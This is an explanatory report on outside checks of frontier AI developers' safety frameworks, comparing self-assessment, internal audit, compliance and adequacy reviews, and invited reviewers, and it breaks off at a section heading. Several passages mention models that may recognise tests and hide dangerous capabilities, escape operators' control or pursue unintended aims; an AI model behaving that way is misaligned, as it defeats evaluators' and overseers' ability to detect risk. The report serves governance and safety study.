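# Outside checks on frontier AI developers' risk assessments and safety commitments

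## How developers assess risk, and what an outside check would examine

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train these models, called developers, also decide who may use them and when. Because the frontier moves as models improve, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, an international body, defines it by capability and sets no fixed figure for size or computing power. Legislators needed a figure, so they used the amount of computation in training. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and tracks the rules on them, California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and the EU's AI Act generally applies from 10²⁵.

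Developers and governments worry that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks or escape its operators' control. A developer's risk assessment is its process for judging what harm a model could cause and whether the safeguards are adequate. Many developers describe this process in a safety framework, a public document listing the dangers they test for, the thresholds at which they will act, and what they will then do. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

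In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve developers that had published a framework by May 2025. Zhu (2026) found the same number when collecting every public version for *Silent Revision* in September 2026. Some large developers are still not among the twelve. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute urged four of them (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish a full framework.

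### Where the commitments came from

The first commitments were short, voluntary ones that fifteen leading AI companies signed at the White House in 2023. They included a call for outsiders to attack the models in search of flaws, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023). In the same year METR proposed the longer document now known as a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first one in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

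These promises were voluntary at first and are now partly binding. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to one million dollars per violation, as METR explains. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it. METR's *Published company policies* traces Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in under three years, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label. Anyone checking a developer against its framework must first establish which text was in force on the date in question.

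### The steps of a risk assessment

An imaginary developer, Larkfield, will serve as the example. Its safety framework contains three commitments:

1. Larkfield will test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and every six months after that.
2. If a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons, Larkfield will apply two safeguards: a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests, and a lock on the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that no employee can open alone.
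3. Larkfield's chief risk officer, whom the framework names, will sign every release decision.

Larkfield begins by naming the dangers. The three most common in the frameworks that METR compared are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers' lists otherwise vary. Meta listed cybersecurity together with chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Readers of Larkfield's framework can see the final list, but the company does not disclose which dangers staff considered and dropped, or why.

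The next part is the threshold, the point at which a danger becomes serious enough to act on. Larkfield's threshold is a model that could guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known biological weapon. Real thresholds are similar, but small differences in wording matter. In the versions that METR excerpted, Anthropic asked whether a model would significantly help people with a basic technical background. OpenAI also asked about novices, but measured the help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured it against a world without generative AI. The same model might meet one of these thresholds but not another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, so outsiders often know what a threshold is but not why the company chose it.

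Then Larkfield tests the model. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much access to the model helped novices, measuring how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. A low score on such tests has at least three explanations. The model may lack the ability. The testers may not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out, a problem that seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address. Or the model may have recognised the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which explanation is right, and the developer cannot always tell either.

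Comparing the result with the threshold usually requires judgement. Larkfield's threshold is a sentence about a person with a biology degree, and its test result is a percentage, so somebody has to judge whether 70 per cent on a set of laboratory problems amounts to the danger in the sentence. OpenAI had to make a similar judgement in 2026 about its model Astra. In August it said that Astra might have reached the level its framework labels Critical for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. The public could read the conclusion and the evidence OpenAI chose to publish, but could not follow the argument among the staff who reached that conclusion or learn how close the decision was.

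Above the threshold, Larkfield must apply its two safeguards. Their timing matters as well as their strength. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Outsiders can attack Larkfield's filter through the public product, but they cannot learn how often it failed in private trials or examine the lock on the weights. Developers may repeat this part of the process. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests.

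Someone then decides whether to release the model. According to OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews the reports on a model, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override that group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Larkfield's simpler rule is that one named officer signs, but the signature does not record who objected or how much pressure the officer was under to meet a launch date.

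Larkfield's last step is to report its results. Developers usually publish test results alongside a new model in a document called a system card, and NPR notes that these cards can give little detail on how the developer reached its results. If Larkfield leaves out a test it ran, readers of the card won't know to ask about it.

### The information gap

At every step, the people who run the process know more than the customers, governments and rival companies that rely on it. Homewood and colleagues point out that the developer's own senior managers, board of directors and most employees also have little view of how their colleagues carry out the framework. A member of Larkfield's board, for example, may see one slide on which the model is below the threshold, with no way to tell whether the testers had two months or four days, or whether one of them disagreed. An outside check may therefore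 be useful to a developer's own leadership. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems that they had not taken to upper management.

External scrutiny is any examination of a model or its developer by people whom the developer does not employ. Anderljung and colleagues give it two purposes. The first is to verify what developers claim, since a company may know of a harm and hide it, as the tobacco industry did for roughly fifty years. The second is to discover what the developer has missed, because a general-purpose model can behave in far more ways than any one team will think to try. Verification requires records and staff who will answer questions. Discovery, which is useful even when nobody doubts the developer's honesty, requires access to the model and people with unusual ideas about how to break it.

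### Kinds of external scrutiny

People in the field use half a dozen terms for outside checks, sometimes loosely. It helps to sort them by the question each check answers.

| Kind | Question | What outsiders would do at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can someone who tries hard make the model or its safeguards fail? | Try to get weapon instructions past the filter |
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and how does it tend to behave? | Run their own biology tests and compare the scores with Larkfield's |
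| Compliance review | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Check test dates, filter records and signatures |
| Adequacy review | Would the framework, if followed, keep risk acceptably low? | Ask whether the threshold and the two safeguards are good enough |
| Audit | Do the developer's claims hold up against a stated standard? | Examine non-public records by a set procedure and issue a formal opinion |
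| Embedded assessment | Does the work inside the developer match what it reports? | Spend weeks in the building, with access to systems, documents and staff |

The rows of the table overlap. An audit differs from a review mainly in formality. Homewood and colleagues use "review" for voluntary checks, often against standards a company has set for itself, and associate "audit" with legal duties, more standardised procedures and usually a higher level of assurance. A formal audit can still be narrow. From January 2028 an Illinois law, SB 315, will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. METR reads the law as a check on procedure, with the auditor establishing whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. In the table's terms, that is a legally required compliance review. This narrow scope also explains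 how NPR could report in 2026, after Illinois had passed its audit requirement, that no law yet mandates outside evaluation.

Reviewers embedded inside a developer could take on any of the other tasks in the table, so embedded assessment is as much a way of working as a separate kind of check. It is also new. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

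### How a developer can comply and still fall short

Compliance and adequacy are easy to confuse because reviews of both start from the same document. Suppose Larkfield has just released a model that crossed its biological threshold, and a reviewer is checking compliance. The records show a full round of tests nine days before release. The filter was running on launch day. Every request to open the weights was approved by two employees, and the chief risk officer signed the decision the evening before the launch. The reviewer finds that Larkfield kept all three commitments and passes the company.

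A second reviewer, with the same records, assesses whether the commitments are adequate. She finds that the filter catches dangerous requests in English but misses most of them in other languages, and that the framework sets no standard for how well the filter must work. The tests measure textbook knowledge, but the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work, so a future model could stay under the threshold and still be dangerous. Larkfield promised to test before release, but by then its own staff had used the model for three months without safeguards, and the framework does not cover internal use. The officer has to sign, but the framework does not specify when she must refuse. None of these problems breaks a commitment, but Larkfield fails the adequacy review because it promised too little.

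A developer can also break a commitment without making anyone less safe, as Larkfield would have done if the officer had signed a day late. A breach therefore doesn't show danger by itself. Full compliance is weak evidence of safety when the developer chooses its own commitments, and the vaguer those commitments are, the easier they are to keep.

The two reviews also need different evidence. A reviewer can begin an adequacy review with only the published text. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks this way, using 65 criteria, according to Zhu. To finish an adequacy review, though, the reviewer has to know how the developer applies the text. The weakness of Larkfield's filter, for example, appears nowhere in its framework. A compliance review can hardly begin without internal records.

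### Four views and four questions

People disagree about who should do this checking, if anyone. Some think developers should run and report their own assessments. Others want developers to invite independent reviewers, or want a profession of licensed private auditors to do the work, or want the law to require outside checks. The disagreement is over four questions: whether developers keep their commitments and whether those commitments are worth checking; how much outside reviewers must see, and whether they can see it safely; whether reviewers can be independent of a developer that gives them access or pays them; and whether outside reviews find problems and change decisions.

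## The view that developers should run and report their own assessments

Developers already assess their own models, so this view would require less change than the other three. Developers would continue to test their models, judge the results and decide on release. They would publish enough for others to form an opinion of their conduct, but outsiders would have no right to investigate further.

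Few people defend exactly this view. President Trump came close in September 2026, when he praised the "tremendous self-policing" of AI companies and told reporters that "they have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. But the voluntary White House accord he had just signed with six company leaders also calls for an external auditor.

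Trade associations have made most of the arguments for this view. NetChoice, TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, criticised the audit requirement in Illinois. CCIA and SIIA, two more technology associations, opposed a similar duty in Massachusetts in their *Comments on MA H 5227 Section 106* (2026), citing "significant practical and implementation concerns". These groups object to a legal duty, which is different from objecting to reviewers a developer invites.

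The best-known developers do not support this view. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes OpenAI's support for a federal requirement. The strongest case for self-assessment therefore has to combine arguments from several people, some of whom favour outside checks.

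### Expertise

Developers usually know their own models best. OpenAI describes three ways it measures whether a model behaves as intended. Staff run fixed sets of tests on each new model. They monitor training and the company's own use of its models, and can pause a training run if warning signs appear. They also give AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. An agent alters a task, observes how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. An outsider would struggle to reproduce the second and third methods without the developer's data and computers.

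Outside assessors have little capacity by comparison. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, told Illinois legislators that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models. A representative of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, replied that there are ways to audit the companies.

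How much this matters depends on what the outsider is checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model from audits of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and audits of governance (who may approve a release, and who may overrule them). Auditing the model requires specialists, who are scarce. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills for the surrounding systems, and governance audits have well-established methods. At Larkfield, judging the biology tests requires a biologist, but any competent auditor can check whether two employees approved each time the weights were opened.

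Expert teams can also have blind spots. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that what it learns from its researchers' use of a model may not hold for other users. Outsiders need the developer's staff to explain things to them, but that isn't a reason to accept the staff's conclusions without checking them.

### Changing methods, and the case for iteration

An audit compares conduct with a standard, and a standard takes time to settle. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the most developed argument that AI risk management cannot wait for a settled standard. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

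Karnofsky first compared AI with older industries. Risk assessment at a nuclear plant covers a limited set of events, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators look for effects on health indicators chosen in advance. Risk assessment for AI has no such defined scope. To assess the danger of biological weapons alone, a developer would want to know which parts of weapons production a model could help with, which kinds of people it could help, and by how much. Developers had no past cases to study and no statistics on frequency. Karnofsky thought that mature answers could take decades, and that dangerous models might arrive before then.

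Karnofsky proposed that developers treat a safety framework as software companies treat a new product, by releasing an early version, finding out what is wrong with it, and improving it. Google DeepMind had called its first framework exploratory, and OpenAI had marked its own "Beta". Critics complained that such documents were vague. Karnofsky replied that the realistic alternative was no risk management until the science had settled. He suggested judging companies by how often they revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the open questions they had listed.

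Industry groups made a narrower version of the point in 2026. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) objects that the standards, certifying bodies and methods needed for the required audits "simply do not exist". TechNet's representative warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

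These objections are strong against adequacy reviews. Two honest experts could disagree about whether Larkfield's filter is strong enough, and there is no agreed standard to settle the matter. The objections are much weaker against compliance reviews, because the reviewer judges the developer by its own framework, in the version in force at the time. Karnofsky himself left room for outside checks, and one option he gave legislators was to require third-party audits but leave the details to the companies.

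Karnofsky (2026) restated the argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, by which time he worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its framework. He argued that rigid promises about an unpredictable future can commit a company to work with little safety value, take safety staff away from better uses of their time, and tempt people to satisfy the wording of a rule while missing its purpose. He thought ambitious but achievable goals worked better. His example was the effort to stop users from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which needed many departments to cooperate. He believed they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal.

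The same post contains some of the best evidence against self-assessment. Under the older framework, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, and his remedy was to remove the automatic consequence so that staff could report the risk candidly. That probably helps, but a developer's customers and investors would still prefer good news. Another remedy is to have someone with less at stake make the judgement, or a second one.

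Karnofsky also favours moving in that direction. He called external review "both high-stakes and experimental", but said that Anthropic wanted to make it regular as soon as possible. He also agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies". Some readers doubted that a framework under constant revision could bind anyone. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky had anticipated the objection in the post, where he described the revision as a long and laborious process that he began pushing for in February 2025. Such a process makes careless revision harder, but the company controls it.

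### Leaks

Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's policy director, said that the audits and data-sharing in a proposed federal law "could risk entrepreneurs’ trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access is someone an attacker could bribe, deceive or hack. Gomez and colleagues accept that deeper technical access improves an audit but increases the security risk, and that auditors on the developer's own staff expose less information. Karnofsky says that a reviewer who has seen confidential material could also criticise a company unfairly, and the company could not defend itself without revealing that material.

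The risk depends on what the reviewer sees. Someone checking whether Larkfield's risk officer signed on time needs a few records and no access to the weights. The Illinois law lets developers redact reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, but redaction does not protect what the auditor has already read. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees already receive the unredacted version of each risk report, so a few screened reviewers would add little to its exposure. Access to weights or source code is a harder case, where the risk depends on the security controls for visitors.

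### Time and money

Kudon called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. But the Illinois law covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, as Shaw Local notes, so it doesn't apply to the startups he describes.

A large developer can afford an outside review but may not be able to spare the staff for it. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a review that occupied the safety team for three weeks before each release would take almost a fifth of the team's time, some of which would otherwise go into making the models safer. This is a good argument against repeating a full technical review for every model, but a poor one against a yearly check of procedures, since Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheap and unlikely to delay a release. A developer that takes self-assessment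 seriously must keep records and test its controls whether or not an outsider reads the results.

### False reassurance

Suppose a newspaper reports that Larkfield has passed its independent review. Most readers will conclude that the model is safe, even though the reviewer found only that the company had kept three rather weak promises. Regulators and customers might then worry less than if there had been no review.

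Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license independent reviewers. But he told CNBC that reviewers who depended on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He concluded that government should oversee the reviewers, and did not suggest leaving the work to developers.

The danger is real, but it applies to any favourable report, including one that the developer writes about itself. Stating clearly what a report covers reduces it. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside compliance review about once a year and specifies that it will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so anyone who reads that sentence knows that a pass does not show whether the model is safe.

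### Boards and internal auditors

Developers that assess themselves need a way to ensure that bad news reaches the people in charge and, at least sometimes, people outside the company. One option is to rely on the board of directors, which can replace a chief executive who ignores a danger. The White House accord calls for each company to have a board committee that evaluates auditors' reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, also calls for developers to report to their boards on whether their risk management works.

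A board's influence depends on when it hears about a problem and from whom. At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after making the decision. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

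Internal audit gives the board its own source of information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) places it in a model with three lines. At Larkfield, the engineers who build and run the filter would be the first line, and the risk staff who set the tests and challenge the engineers would be the second. The internal auditor would be the third, examining the work of both and reporting to the board without going through the head of safety.

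In the process that Gomez and colleagues describe, a chief audit executive identifies the company's main risks and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. The auditors then test whether the controls work. For example, Larkfield's auditor would choose her own sample of filter records rather than accept one the safety team had prepared. Listed companies and banks have long worked this way. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that frontier developers had this kind of assurance about their governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

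An internal auditor has much of the access and knowledge that outsiders lack. She can be there all year, knows whom to ask, and can examine models that staff use for months before any release. She also creates less risk of a leak. But she can't give the public a reason to believe her, because the developer pays her salary and the board can keep her report private. Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit, meaning that the auditors come to serve the executives they should be examining. Internal audit may help the board learn what staff know while leaving the public no better informed. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement, in which an internal audit chief brings in outside specialists. This makes the audit more credible, but it is then no longer pure self-assessment.

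### Published reports and safety cases

The public mostly has to rely on what developers publish. In its policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months that sets out the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards, and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also promises to disclose every redaction and says it will aim to explain each one briefly.

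A safety case is a more structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Larkfield's might begin with the claim that releasing its model will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Two other claims would support it: that the filter stops almost all dangerous requests, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter. Each would need its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break the filter. This layout makes gaps easier to find. If Larkfield tested the filter only in English, a careful reader could see that the claim about the filter is too broad.

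Writing its own risk assessments can change how a company behaves. Karnofsky worked on a 2025 report arguing that Anthropic's safeguards met its standard, and found that assembling it showed the team its weaknesses. Later, when colleagues proposed loosening a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

A reader can test the logic of these documents but usually has to take the evidence on trust. If Larkfield writes that its filter failed in 2 per cent of trials, outsiders cannot tell whether the true figure was 20 per cent. Nor can they tell what a redacted page contained. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into whether companies follow their own commitments. System cards and risk reports do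 offer some insight, so the complaint is overstated, but the groups are right that outsiders cannot confirm what those documents say.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in its policy, which requires outside review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the overall risk. The company itself decides whether a report meets those conditions.

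### Staff who raise concerns

An employee who knows that Larkfield dropped a test can correct the record if she has a safe way to report it. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, offers more than one recipient, and promises protection from retaliation. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board receives quarterly updates, including on complaints found to be unfounded. The Illinois law requires large developers to provide a similar channel and to give the employee who complained monthly progress updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

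Such a channel works only if employees trust it. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information, and it disputed Balesni's account. The public cannot establish which version is right. A board also cannot learn much from a quarter without complaints, because staff may have had nothing to report or may have been afraid to report it.

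## The view that developers should invite independent reviewers

Internal auditors, published reports and complaint channels all leave the public relying on what a developer chooses to disclose. A developer can change this without waiting for a law by inviting people it does not employ to check its claims. The developer and the reviewers agree on what the reviewers will examine, what they may see and what they may publish.

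The idea is older than safety frameworks. In 2020 OpenAI and its co-authors recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits of AI systems. Among other questions, they wanted to help answer how a developer could verify that its competitors were following good practice. A company that worries about a careless rival therefore has its own reason to support outside checks, as long as the rival accepts them too.

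In November 2023 Anderljung and colleagues set out what outside checks would need to work. They treat governing AI as partly an information problem. Users, campaigners and lawmakers need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably does what people intend, and what effects it has on the world. Without that knowledge, users cannot choose well between products and lawmakers cannot write good rules. Anderljung and colleagues find it hard to imagine a society keeping medicines, aircraft or nuclear plants safe without reliable information about them, and they think the same is true of AI.

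Developers supply much of this information now. Outsiders would improve it by verifying what developers claim and discovering what they have missed.

Anderljung and colleagues argue for voluntary checks, but some of their recommendations call for legislation. The case for starting with voluntary checks comes mainly from Homewood and colleagues, who worked out how a developer could commission a review of its own compliance.

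### Six requirements for useful scrutiny

A bad outside check can make people feel safe when they are not. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company whose auditors failed to report a continuing fraud. The auditors were too close to management and had reasons not to criticise it. They followed formulaic standards, and the committee that oversaw them lacked expertise and resources. To avoid such failures, Anderljung and colleagues propose six requirements, which they call ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

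The first requirement is access, because a tester who sees only the public product can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. Reviewers therefore need a version without safeguards, a way to train the model further, and background information such as the developer's own test results. But wider access makes it more likely that the model, or knowledge of how to build it, will leak. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that reviewers work through a controlled online interface while the weights stay with the developer.

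Reviewers also need what the paper calls a searching attitude. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could likewise tune a model to a fixed set of questions. Fixed tests also go out of date quickly as models improve. Anderljung and colleagues want reviewers to try to break the model and to look for abilities nobody has predicted, and they think such reviewers resemble scientists more than auditors. They suggest paying competing teams for the flaws they find and protecting teams that search in good faith from legal action.

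Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Aviation authorities examine a change to an existing aircraft less closely than an entirely new design. Similarly, a small update to Larkfield's model would need less scrutiny than a model trained by a new method or one that many more people will use. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it, so the initial level of scrutiny has to be based on a prediction from earlier models, and reviewers must be able to raise or lower it as results come in.

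Enron's auditor lacked independence. Anderljung and colleagues argue that independence requires a developer to give up some control over four decisions: who the reviewers are and how they are paid, what they examine and by what methods, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. Keeping control of even one may spoil a review. For example, if Larkfield let the reviewers choose their methods but could stop them from publishing, the public might never learn that the filter misses requests in other languages.

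Reviewers need money and computing power, but developers find it hardest to give them time. New drugs and aircraft designs can go through years of testing. One of several causes of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes was a certification process that Boeing and its regulator rushed to keep up with a competitor's deliveries.

The last requirement is expertise. No single team knows enough to examine a general-purpose model, so reviewers should come from several disciplines, countries and kinds of institution. Some of the knowledge is very scarce. A reviewer judging Larkfield's biology tests, for example, would probably need experience of countering biological weapons, and perhaps only a few government bodies employ such people.

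### How much time reviewers get

Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a frontier model, and more as the risks grow. They noted that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had gone through six months of evaluation, though outsiders may not have had access for all of that time. OpenAI began recruiting external experts about seven months before the launch but did not state how long they had access, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model researched that compilation, and miclchen spot-checked it.

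Recent testing periods are much shorter. In 2025 METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research also had access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. In April 2026 SecureBio spent eight days testing GPT-5.5 for biological risks. The compilation includes only models for which someone published a figure, so it may not represent the whole industry.

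Testers of the same model can also get different amounts of time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, and that some complained the work was less thorough. METR said its own work on o3 and a smaller model lasted three weeks.

The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators given one to three weeks can run existing tests but often find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed. Longer periods allow all of this, but they occupy the developer's staff and can delay a release. The model may also change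 so much during the evaluation that the public receives a different version from the one tested.

Giving outsiders six months before every release would be hard at the current pace of releases. If a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, they would have to start on each model more than two months before its predecessor was released. Review time could instead depend on the size of the change, with months for a large jump in capability and days for a minor update. But three working days for a company's leading model is far too little by either the six-month standard or the EU's four-week one.

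Reviewers who check a developer's conduct depend much less on the last weeks before a launch, because test records and signatures still exist afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues also argued that outsiders should assess whether developers keep their public commitments, and should watch during training for signs that a model is becoming more capable than the developer's safeguards can handle. They did not describe a procedure for checking commitments, but Homewood and colleagues described one in 2025.

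### How a compliance review works

Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote their guide. The guide describes three expected benefits. Staff would follow the company's safety framework more closely, because people tend to perform better when they expect an audit and because outsiders notice lapses that insiders overlook. The board would receive a detailed account of where the company falls short. Governments, customers and competitors would have better grounds for trusting the company. Competitors' trust matters because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what others have released, so evidence that a rival keeps its safeguards running could reduce the pressure to release an untested model. The research on how people behave before an audit comes from other industries, so the first benefit is plausible for AI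 developers but unproven.

A developer that wants a review has to make six decisions, the first of which is who will conduct it. The candidates are the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. Homewood and colleagues rate them on five criteria: knowledge of AI, expertise in risk management, experience with compliance reviews, reputation, and ability to handle confidential information. The Big Four rate highly on everything except knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms know the models well but have never conducted a compliance review. A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm could work together, though the contracts would be more complicated and it might be unclear who is responsible for the result.

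The next choice is what the reviewer may see. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether it has set up the processes it describes. The reviewer needs operational sources, such as interviews, meetings or watching a task from start to finish, to learn what people do from day to day. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves. Access to more evidence justifies more confidence in the reviewer's findings but exposes more of the company's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a four-step scale, AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

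The reviewer also needs criteria for judging compliance. The reviewer can grade each commitment as the framework words it, which takes few resources but leaves a lot to interpretation. Or the developer can turn its commitments into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or missing. The developer, or a firm it hires, lists these controls before the review, and the reviewer tests a random selection. A more elaborate method rates the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

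After a review, the developer can publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the changes it plans to make. Nuclear power plants disclose only that their international association has reviewed them, and the association keeps the findings confidential. A summary is more credible if the reviewer writes it.

The developer should decide in advance what it will do if it fails a review. It can carry on as planned, delay certain actions (such as a release) until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Waiting for full compliance gives staff the strongest incentive to fix problems, but it can hold up a release over a minor problem.

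Finally, reviews can happen whenever the developer likes, at regular intervals, or in response to events such as an incident or a planned release. If the developer chooses the timing, it can wait until its records look good. Regular reviews prevent that but may encourage staff to behave well only when one is due. A review before each release makes use of this tendency, since staff would be most careful when the risk is highest.

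Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages, and a developer can mix them.

| Matter to settle | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four types |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
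| Disclosure | A public statement that a review took place | Overall result to the public, summary to selected bodies | Summary to the public, details to selected bodies |
| Response to failure | No delays | Delays until the developer complies in a few key areas | Delays until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the developer chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues believe that leading developers could manage either of the first two packages for their first review. In the minimalist one, an accounting firm would read organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer would announce that a review had happened, perhaps without giving the result. This would tell outsiders very little, though it might be useful as a rehearsal. The more ambitious one is the least demanding package that would give the public any real information about whether a developer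 keeps its commitments.

### What can go wrong

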